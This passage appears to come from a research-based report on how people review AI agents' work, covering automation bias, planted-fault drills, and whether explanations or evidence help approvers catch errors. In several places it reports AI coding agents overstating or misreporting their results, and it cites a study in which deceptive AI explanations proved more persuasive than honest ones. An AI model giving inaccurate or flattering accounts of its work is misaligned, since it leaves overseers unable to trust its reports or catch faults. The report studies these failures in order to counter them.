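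The main reason seems to be that the models did not check. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it separately to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise both. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed assurances at least as often as alarms. It lost almost nothing on the first set of functions but lost 11 points on a later set.

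The researchers tried several ways of making the models more careful with false assurances.

| Intervention | Change in detection with false assurances |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, not significant |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 points at first, but only +8 and not significant on new functions |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | No effect |
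| Remove the assurances | No effect, and 10 points fewer flaws detected when the notes were true |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | +5 points, not significant |
| Check each claim in a separate step and withhold the refuted ones | +6 points, not significant |
| Check each claim in a separate step and list the refuted ones | +12 points for deepseek-chat on new functions; +6 and not significant for qwen-plus |

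Listing refuted claims has the best support, because the researchers fixed the method and the hypothesis before testing them on 300 unseen pairs. It also doubles the number of calls to the model. The study used invented notes and functions taken out of their surrounding program, so a real analyser's mistakes may have larger or smaller effects. Still, many pipelines use a model mainly to filter a tool's alarms, which these models already examine, so a team with such a pipeline should add a separate check of the all-clears.

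### Filling in the facts by program

A team can avoid some of these losses by not letting a model write the facts. A program copies counts, skipped checks and failures from the raw records, and the model writes only a commentary that links to them. For the online shop, the result might look like this:

| Part of the summary | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Version checked | Release 8.2, identical to the version awaiting approval | Program |
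| Passed at the first attempt | 391 | Program |
| Failed, then passed | 3, with the logs of both attempts | Program |
| Did not run | 6, including the refund check | Program |
| Severe failures | 0 in 300 test purchases (95% upper bound 1%) | Program |
| Commentary | All three reruns involved the payment service (logs 1–3). Refunds remain untested in this version (skipped check 4). | Language model |

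The first row would have shown that "deployed and healthy" was an error, because the health check had examined a different version. The fourth row keeps the skipped refund check visible even if the model leaves it out of its commentary.

The program can only be as accurate as the records it reads. Since a platform's final status can count a skipped check as a success, the program has to read the raw outcome of every attempt. It also needs records that the agent cannot change. In the *Truthgate* experiment, the host computer reran the original tests on the finished code and logged every change to a file. Agents often have good reason to alter tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, where the task called for new tests, they edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. A count of passed checks should therefore separate the original tests from those the agent wrote or altered.

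Having a program fill in the fields also does not prevent the most common kind of false claim, which is overstating what the work achieved. Of Yang and colleagues' 339 cases, 13% misreported quantities, actions or check results, and another 4% credited results to the wrong version. These are the errors a program prevents most directly, and they make up about one in six cases. Most of the rest were overstatements, which a model could repeat in its commentary beside an accurate table.

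Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of success in the commentary include the version, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. In the plugin case, the agent would have reported that the plugin started with a mock client in 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program still needed checking. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead to better decisions, and display experiments are needed to learn how people react to model-written explanations. A link to the record alone may not be enough. Printing the contradicting line of code did not help the models in *Trusting the Tool*, and a hurried approver may also ignore it.

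Another model can check the commentary before the approver sees it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which compares each claim with the agent's records. Its published error rates imply that about 20% of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful. Of the claims it let through, 3.3% were unfaithful, compared with 9.8% when the same underlying model received only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The researchers used their own labels as the correct answers and acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors.

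If a team scores commentary only by the number of false claims, a model can do well by saying almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the scoring method rates an accurate report above two others about the same work, one that overstates it and one that hedges too much.

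## Why reviewers stop looking: theory and laboratory tests

An accurate summary helps only if the approver reads it and opens the records behind anything odd. Checking takes time and usually turns up nothing. Psychologists have studied how people do this kind of checking for decades, mostly with flight simulators and searches for hidden objects.

### When looking pays

A simple cost-benefit model predicts when an approver who weighs only their own interests will take a closer look at a release. Looking pays when

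p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the approver's estimate of the chance that the release has a serious fault, and *d* is the chance that looking would find it. *L* is the approver's own loss from missing the fault, and *c* is the effort of looking.

Suppose an approver believes that one release in 200 is faulty, so *p* is 0.005. Reading the logs would reveal half of the faults, and each missed fault would take the approver 200 minutes to repair and explain. On average, reading the logs saves 0.005 × 0.5 × 200 = 0.5 minutes, or 30 seconds. An approver who follows the model will skip the logs if reading them takes two minutes but will read them if it takes 18 seconds.

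This approver isn't being lazy, but the model includes only the approver's own loss, which may be a small part of the total. If the whole company loses 20,000 minutes of work to a faulty release, the same look saves the company 50 minutes on average.

Passed checks lower *p*, as they should. In the earlier example, a pass reduced the risk from 5% to 1.2%. The value of looking also falls, from 5 minutes to 1.2, so a two-minute look is no longer worth the time. If the check never ran but the summary counts it as passed, the approver will skip a look that was worth taking.

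Experiments suggest that the effort required affects how people review AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites a similar finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Experiments on display design test ways to make verification easier.

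The model doesn't include how the approver forms an estimate of *p*. Someone who never looks finds no faults, and may take this as evidence that there are none. Looking is also a deliberate choice in the model, but people's minds can drift even when they intend to look.

### Rare faults and the threshold for refusal

An approver can also look at a fault and dismiss it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence, separates two causes of such misses, low sensitivity and a high threshold. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty items from sound ones. The threshold, which researchers usually call the criterion, is how much evidence the person needs before calling an item faulty.

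For example, suppose an approver gives each release a suspicion score. Scores for sound and faulty releases follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for sound releases and 2 for faulty ones. The gap of 2 measures the approver's sensitivity. An approver who refuses everything above a score of 1 misses 16% of faulty releases and wrongly refuses 16% of sound ones. If the threshold rises to 2, the approver misses 50% of faulty releases and wrongly refuses only 2% of sound ones, even though sensitivity hasn't changed.

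The best threshold depends on how common faults are. Let *s* be the gap between the averages, *p* the share of releases that are faulty, and *m* how many times worse a miss is than a wrong refusal. The threshold that minimises the total harm is

s/2 + ln[(1 − p) / (m × p)] / s

If half of all releases are faulty and missing a fault is as bad as wrongly refusing a release, the best threshold is 1. If only 1% are faulty, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and an approver who uses it misses 90% of the faults while making as few errors as possible overall. Even if a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best threshold is 1.8 and the approver still misses 42% of the faults.

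Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. ASIS International's *Spotting IEDs Amid the iPods* (2007) reports a miss rate of 16% when 10% of the pictures contained a target.

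Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the volunteers had seen the target but answered too quickly. They asked 20 people to look for tools in 1,400 pictures of everyday objects, and gave half the people a key for reversing their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, and the difference between those two rates was not statistically significant. In fast, repetitive work, many misses are slips by people who have got used to answering "no". A team whose approvers click through many requests could catch some of these slips by letting approvers withdraw an approval before it takes effect.

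Slips are a less likely explanation in slower work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. They spread the additions over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic.

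The two readings differed in setting as well as in the frequency of cancer. The second took place in a laboratory, and the radiologists knew it was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the difference in results.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting them rose sharply, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated.

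The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for jobs where people rarely learn of their mistakes.

How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people find it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports results from Airport Scanner, a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who often sees failed payment tests may likewise overlook a kind of fault that last occurred three years ago.

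### When a machine is already watching

In visual search, people have to find the target themselves. For approvers, a machine has usually already run the checks, which changes how they behave. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed marked points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone.

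Half of the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told them that the gauges and the map were always correct but that the aid could make mistakes. Each student faced 100 events, and the aid failed in two ways:

- At six events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), whereas students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). These were omission errors.
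- At six other events, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%). These were commission errors.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would see the improvement and miss the new errors.

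On average, the students underestimated the aid, believing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, as the cost-benefit model predicts. (Skitka's discussion at one point reverses this relationship, but the correlations in the results are negative.) Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

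Pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. An approver's own account of what they examined is therefore weak evidence.

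A machine's failures can be harder to notice when it performs steadily. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993 by comparing automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. Among people who had other tasks besides monitoring, those with the constant kind were substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind.

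### Attention and its limits as an explanation

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that poor monitoring and automation bias overlap and depend on similar processes of attention. When several tasks compete, people move their attention away from the one that a machine is handling. If nothing goes wrong, they have little reason to move it back. They may even look at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners are vulnerable, and that practice and instructions don't prevent the problem.

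Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). This would help explain why people miss things even when looking takes almost no effort.

Romeo and Conti's *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), a review of 35 studies in the journal *AI & Society*, attributes automation bias only partly to attention and excessive trust. It also cites users' knowledge of AI, their professional expertise, how their trust develops over time, and how hard the machine's output is to verify. The review disputes the assumption that explanations reduce automation bias. Complicated or misleading explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced people.

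In a review of earlier work, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people show automation bias even when they have only one task, possibly because the machine's output is hard to verify. An organisation that frees approvers from other duties may therefore still need to make the evidence easier to examine.

### Warnings, accountability and practice with failures

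The most obvious remedy is to tell people to verify the machine's recommendations. Skitka's second experiment tested this and three other remedies with 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member, who also had arithmetic to do | No significant effect | No significant effect |
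| The word "Verify" beside each instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Training that they must verify every instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Training about omission and commission errors | No significant effect | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 with normal training |

Only the last remedy helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A summary line such as "Please review carefully" resembles the "Verify" prompt, so there is little reason to expect it to work. A second approver may not help much either if both approvers rely on the same machine and each expects the other to check.

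Accountability has had mixed results. In cost-benefit terms, it raises *L*, the approver's own loss from a miss. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the double-checking, since conscientious pilots may do both.

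Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) found a clearer effect among students. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they do not necessarily conflict. The student result suggests that organisations should hold approvers accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. If managers ask only about late releases, approvers have more reason to avoid spending time on checks and no added reason to worry about missing a problem.

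People can also learn from seeing the machine fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 people running a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others experienced its failures. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information each person examined before accepting a diagnosis.

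Those who had experienced failures examined more of it, but many still examined too little, and the training did not eliminate commission errors. This qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training. A team could apply the result by having new approvers work through past releases where the summary was green but the product was broken. But the experiment was small and did not establish how long the benefit lasts.

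### Planting faults in the stream

Training happens once, but planted faults can remind people throughout their work that the machine misses things. The best-known example is threat image projection in airport baggage screening. The software adds a fictional threat, a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb, to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If the screener misses a fictional threat, the system displays a message afterward.

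Airports use the results to assess screeners as well as to train them. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who detect too few fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

The cost-benefit model shows why planting faults might change behaviour. If 0.5% of releases have a real fault and managers plant faults in another 2%, the approver will encounter one in about 2.5% of releases. If missing a planted fault is as bad for the approver as missing a real one, looking is worth 2.5 minutes on average instead of 0.5, so a two-minute look is justified.

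*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in four experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the pictures. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 pictures with feedback, either in one batch or scattered through the task. False alarms remained rare. In a later experiment, planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68% to 76%.

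The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to find two different letters and only one appeared among the planted targets, they did not get better at finding the other. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at items resembling the more frequently planted letter and did not inspect more items. If a company plants only broken refunds, its approvers may learn to look only for those.

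Planting targets improved detection even without feedback, so the main cause was probably that people expected more targets. Feedback improved accuracy overall and seemed to help most with the letter planted less often. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend feedback, particularly after a miss.

Evidence from real work is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. They also note that the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily study which settings work best.

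*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Inserting known cases might still help someone who works alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback succeeded, and they also increased false alarms.

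Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted items. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from the system at a European airport. After correcting for how they chose the images, they estimated that 34% showed a technical flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for threats inside a bag. Screeners at this airport detected 88% of fictional threats, but some of these may have been easier to spot than a real weapon. Reviewers could likewise recognise a planted software fault, for example by an unfamiliar author or an odd submission time.

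Planting faults can also damage trust. Reviewers may resent the deception and start to treat real faults as drills. If 2% of bags contain a fictional threat and almost none contain a real one, a screener who sees a bomb has good reason to think it is fictional. The airport system limits this danger by revealing within moments whether the threat was fictional. In the mammogram study, Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was fictional as soon as they tried to file an abnormal report. A software team would also need a dependable way to remove planted faults before release.

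Planting faults makes them more common, which may lower people's threshold for flagging one. This is useful if the planting continues, but the measured catch rate then applies only to those conditions. A brief trial with many planted faults could make approvers seem more vigilant than they normally are. Infrequent planting avoids this but produces little data. An approver who catches 10 of 12 planted faults in a year could have a true catch rate from about 52% to 98%, so a team should pool results across people or years before judging anyone.

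### From the laboratory to expert sign-off

Many of the largest error rates come from people with little stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. The four without bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, and the bias was much weaker. Several of the other six used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. With so few studies, the effects of expertise, motivation and difficulty are hard to separate.

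In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues tested experts on a familiar task, asking 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Because the two studies counted errors differently, the 7% is not directly comparable to the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed.

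Laboratory monitoring would also differ from sign-off even if the participants were experts. The aid failed in 12 of the 100 events that Skitka's students saw, but an approver may see a green summary every working day for months before one is wrong. An approver who refuses a release may also face an angry manager and a missed deadline, while the students could act on whatever they noticed.

The students had an accurate gauge on the same screen as the aid, so a glance was enough to see that the aid was wrong. Approvers often have no such gauge. The approver of a software release may have to open several logs, understand them and decide whether they are reliable. The students' error rates therefore measure how often people ignore clear evidence in front of them, but not how often an approver who did look would find the fault.

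## Verdict, explanation or evidence: experiments on what to display

A machine's answer can be shown alone, with an explanation of why it is right, or with the evidence needed to check it. Explanations are popular because they are quick to read and easy to generate with language models. But in several experiments they made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. Evidence keeps people more critical, but it takes longer to read and can lead them to reject correct answers.

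### Full source, passages or a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support in an experiment with 162 members of the US public. Participants judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers false but plausible.

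Only one group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
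| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| True answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the two rows above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were false. Correct judgments are the true answers accepted plus the false answers caught, and accepted answers are the true answers accepted plus the false answers missed. Subtracting the accepted percentage from the correct percentage therefore gives the false answers caught minus those missed. For the full article, this is 85.7 − 71.5 = 14.2 points. Since the false answers caught and missed add up to 30 points, people caught about 74% of the false answers and missed about 26%.

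People who saw explanations therefore missed about six in ten false answers. Irons and colleagues found that this group was significantly worse at catching false answers than either of the others. But the three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or confidence, and the group with explanations was the fastest. It also rated its support as significantly more useful than the full-article group did. A company that measured only speed, accuracy and satisfaction would probably choose the explanations.

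Overall accuracy is an even worse guide when errors are rare. If 5% of the answers were false and people behaved the same way, people shown explanations would be right 95% of the time and people shown passages 84%. The explanations would look much better, even though people using them would still miss most of the errors.

The explanations also raised trust in the system that produced the answers. Average trust was 5.4 on a seven-point scale with explanations, compared with 4.3 with passages and 4.1 with the full article. People did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other kinds of support, but they seem to have treated an explanation as a reason to trust the original answer.

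Participants in this experiment read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to false answers anyway. A model told to look for errors might have helped people more, so the result applies best to explanations that argue for a conclusion, as a coding agent's report on its own work often does.

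The passages had the opposite drawback. People accepted 64.7% of the answers although 70% were true, a sign of under-reliance. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages did not contain enough to confirm it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar trade-off. People who saw an AI system's explanation without its recommendation relied less on the system when it was wrong, but their under-reliance score averaged 41, compared with 18 for people who saw a recommendation. A design that let people compare the evidence for each possible answer reduced the under-reliance score to 24.

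The best support may also depend on how complicated the answer is. For simple facts, such as a location, Irons and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but not significantly (p = 0.08). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

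For the online shop, a short log extract may be enough to confirm that a particular payment test passed. But a claim that "the checkout is ready" depends on many results, so the approver needs an easy way to reach all of them.

### More acceptance without better decisions

Research on older AI systems found the same problem. In Bansal, Wu and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people performed three kinds of task with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

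In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a competition for ideas to improve global health. The evaluators worked without AI, with only an AI recommendation to pass or reject each entry, or with the recommendation and written reasons.

Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation when they could see it, and the effect was strongest for recommendations to reject. Adding reasons made them agree even more often but did not improve their decisions. A newer version of the paper, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reports that reasons led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

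The versions disagree about whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI. The 2025 paper reports that AI recommendations improved screening with or without reasons, while the newer version reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. Both report that adding reasons had no benefit. In this competition, the harmful errors were mostly unjustified rejections, because the AI's reasons influenced screeners most when it recommended rejection. An approver reading reasons to release software might instead approve it wrongly, but the experiment did not test that.

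Making the explanation less persuasive may not help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

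None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further. A later exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Removing exaggerated language from a summary may therefore not be enough to make its explanation harmless.

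Even text with no useful content may increase confidence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on a language model acting as the judge. High-quality explanations did not improve its accuracy on any of five tasks, but both they and placebo text raised its stated confidence. The explanations also made the judge worse at flagging unreliable predictions about unfamiliar kinds of data. People may react differently, but the result also matters for the many teams that now have models review other models' work.

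Persuasiveness is also a poor sign of honesty. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations in 2023. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the system's answer easier to check.

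This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' result, because an explanation may make an answer easier to check but may also convince people that there is less need to check it. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose the shop's release tool has to explain why three tests failed and then passed. It could write:

- "The failures were caused by a temporary network problem and do not affect the release."
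- "All three tests failed at 02:14 with a timeout from the payment provider. The provider's status page lists an outage from 02:10 to 02:20."

The first explanation is reassuring but leaves the approver with just as many logs to read. The approver can check the second in less than a minute by opening the status page, and will probably find out if the tool has invented the outage.

The explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment interpreted facts about the student or worker that were already on the screen, and people had no independent way to look up the answer before deciding. The explanations gave them more to read but did not make the predictions easier to verify.

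The screening experiment offers some support for this account. An earlier version of the paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), separated objective criteria, which evaluators could compare with facts in the application, from subjective ones. Evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons, but reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts.

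Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective recommendation to reject were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with reasons. Written reasons may give an attentive reader something specific to dispute. But people who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more to confirm their doubts, so the extra attention did not necessarily cause the overrides.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that the best kind of support depends on the task. Explanations produced the best performance on logical reasoning problems expressed in language, possibly because readers can follow a verbal argument and look for the faulty step, which they cannot easily do with a prediction about a student's grades.

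An explanation can also reveal a problem that the verdict does not show. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders and received an AI system's predictions of whether borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, which a risk score alone would not have shown, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation.

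People do not reliably choose the support that helps them most. In another of Chan's experiments, participants undervalued explanations even when these improved their decisions. In a study by Irons and colleagues, participants liked the explanations that made them worse at catching errors. Teams therefore need to test displays on cases with known errors instead of asking approvers which they prefer.

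### Explanations and the reader's own knowledge

Approvers sometimes have information that the automated checks don't provide. The shop's approver, for example, had a message from customer support about broken refunds, which no check had covered. A long explanation of the check results could draw attention away from that message.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this kind of situation with 752 people who acted as hiring managers and saw no AI reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust but reduced their use of knowledge that only they had. An approval page could ask "Do you know of any problem that these checks would not cover?" before displaying the results. This might bring the support message into the decision, but the experiment did not test such a question.

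Experts can also adopt a machine's reasoning without realising how much it has influenced them. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data. Each specialist analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

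The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most later remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. But when asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

These choices were not errors, because neither option was wrong. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was also less certain, because the direct effect of its preference, 17 percentage points, was not statistically significant. The result still matters for organisations that require written reasons from approvers. A well-argued justification may repeat the machine's summary, so it doesn't prove that the approver examined the evidence independently. Comparing the two texts would reveal obvious copying, but an approver can also agree with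 the machine's argument after checking it carefully.

### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt this kind of acceptance. The interface may delay the machine's answer, require people to give their own answer first, or prompt them to consider risks and alternatives. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

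People disliked the designs that most reduced over-reliance. The benefits were also larger for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. An organisation that adopts cognitive forcing may therefore get complaints about the most effective version and smaller improvements among the people least inclined to check.

People who commit to an answer first may also fail to defend it when it is right. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, the agent's preference raised by 53 percentage points the chance that specialists would switch from a side they had already taken. A coin flip had decided which side the agent would argue for, so its preference alone was not a good reason to switch, although new evidence would have been.

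People can also hold on to a wrong first answer. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing a model's work. They warn that an initial human error can influence the final judgment, and that compulsory verification can become a formality. The proposal has not been tested with working accountants, so its effect on the quality of their decisions is unknown.

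Another approach shows the evidence first and delays only the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for food scientists who query a database of facts from research papers. Before revealing the AI's answer, the system lets them inspect the facts it retrieved and how it interpreted their question. They can trace a doubtful claim to the original sentence, correct the retrieved material and generate a new answer.

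This gives people something specific to examine during the delay, whereas a simple countdown only makes them wait. Six researchers with experience in food science used the system, and some found discrepancies before the answer appeared. The study described how they worked but did not measure whether they caught more errors than with an ordinary chatbot. It also reported that users could not tell a fact was missing if it was in neither the retrieved material nor their own knowledge.

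A release page could use the same order, first listing the parts of the shop that had changed, the checks that covered them and any checks that did not run. The approver would record any concerns before seeing the machine's recommendation. For routine releases, approvers might soon do this without much thought, so a team could reserve it for large changes or those with skipped checks.

### Confidence scores and hedged wording

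A confidence score is a number attached to an answer, such as "90% likely to be correct". It is calibrated if answers marked 90% are right nine times out of ten. To be useful, the score must also distinguish doubtful answers from safe ones.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20. If every answer has a score of 90%, the scores are calibrated, but they don't help the reviewer choose which answers to check. Checking 20 at random would find two errors on average. If the system instead gives 20 answers a score of 70% and the other 80 a score of 95%, and these scores are also calibrated, six of the errors are among the 20 lower-scored answers. A reviewer who checks those 20 will find three times as many errors.

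This may be why confidence information has sometimes worked where explanations did not. Marusich and colleagues report that in their 2024 research, information about a system's uncertainty improved people's decisions compared with a prediction alone. That research included the cases used in their later experiment, where explanations brought no improvement. An explanation supports the prediction being shown, but a confidence score can also show which predictions need more attention.

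A more recent comparison is less certain. SmarterArticles' blog article *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation and 37.5% when they saw a probability. These results come from the same research as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The first version of that paper described explanations as dangerous because they made the AI more persuasive.

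The researchers later revised their conclusion after a new analysis found that differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They wrote that "no single support strategy is universally effective". The gap may be real, but the experiment is too weak to justify replacing every explanation with a probability. Even when shown probabilities, people missed most mistakes.

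Language models generate text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and software can display these probabilities as if they measured confidence in the answer. Huang and colleagues point out that the likelihood of the words is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct. Before showing a model's scores to approvers, a team should therefore compare them with the model's actual errors on similar tasks. If the team lacks enough cases for this comparison, showing counts from the checks is safer than showing a precise-looking percentage.

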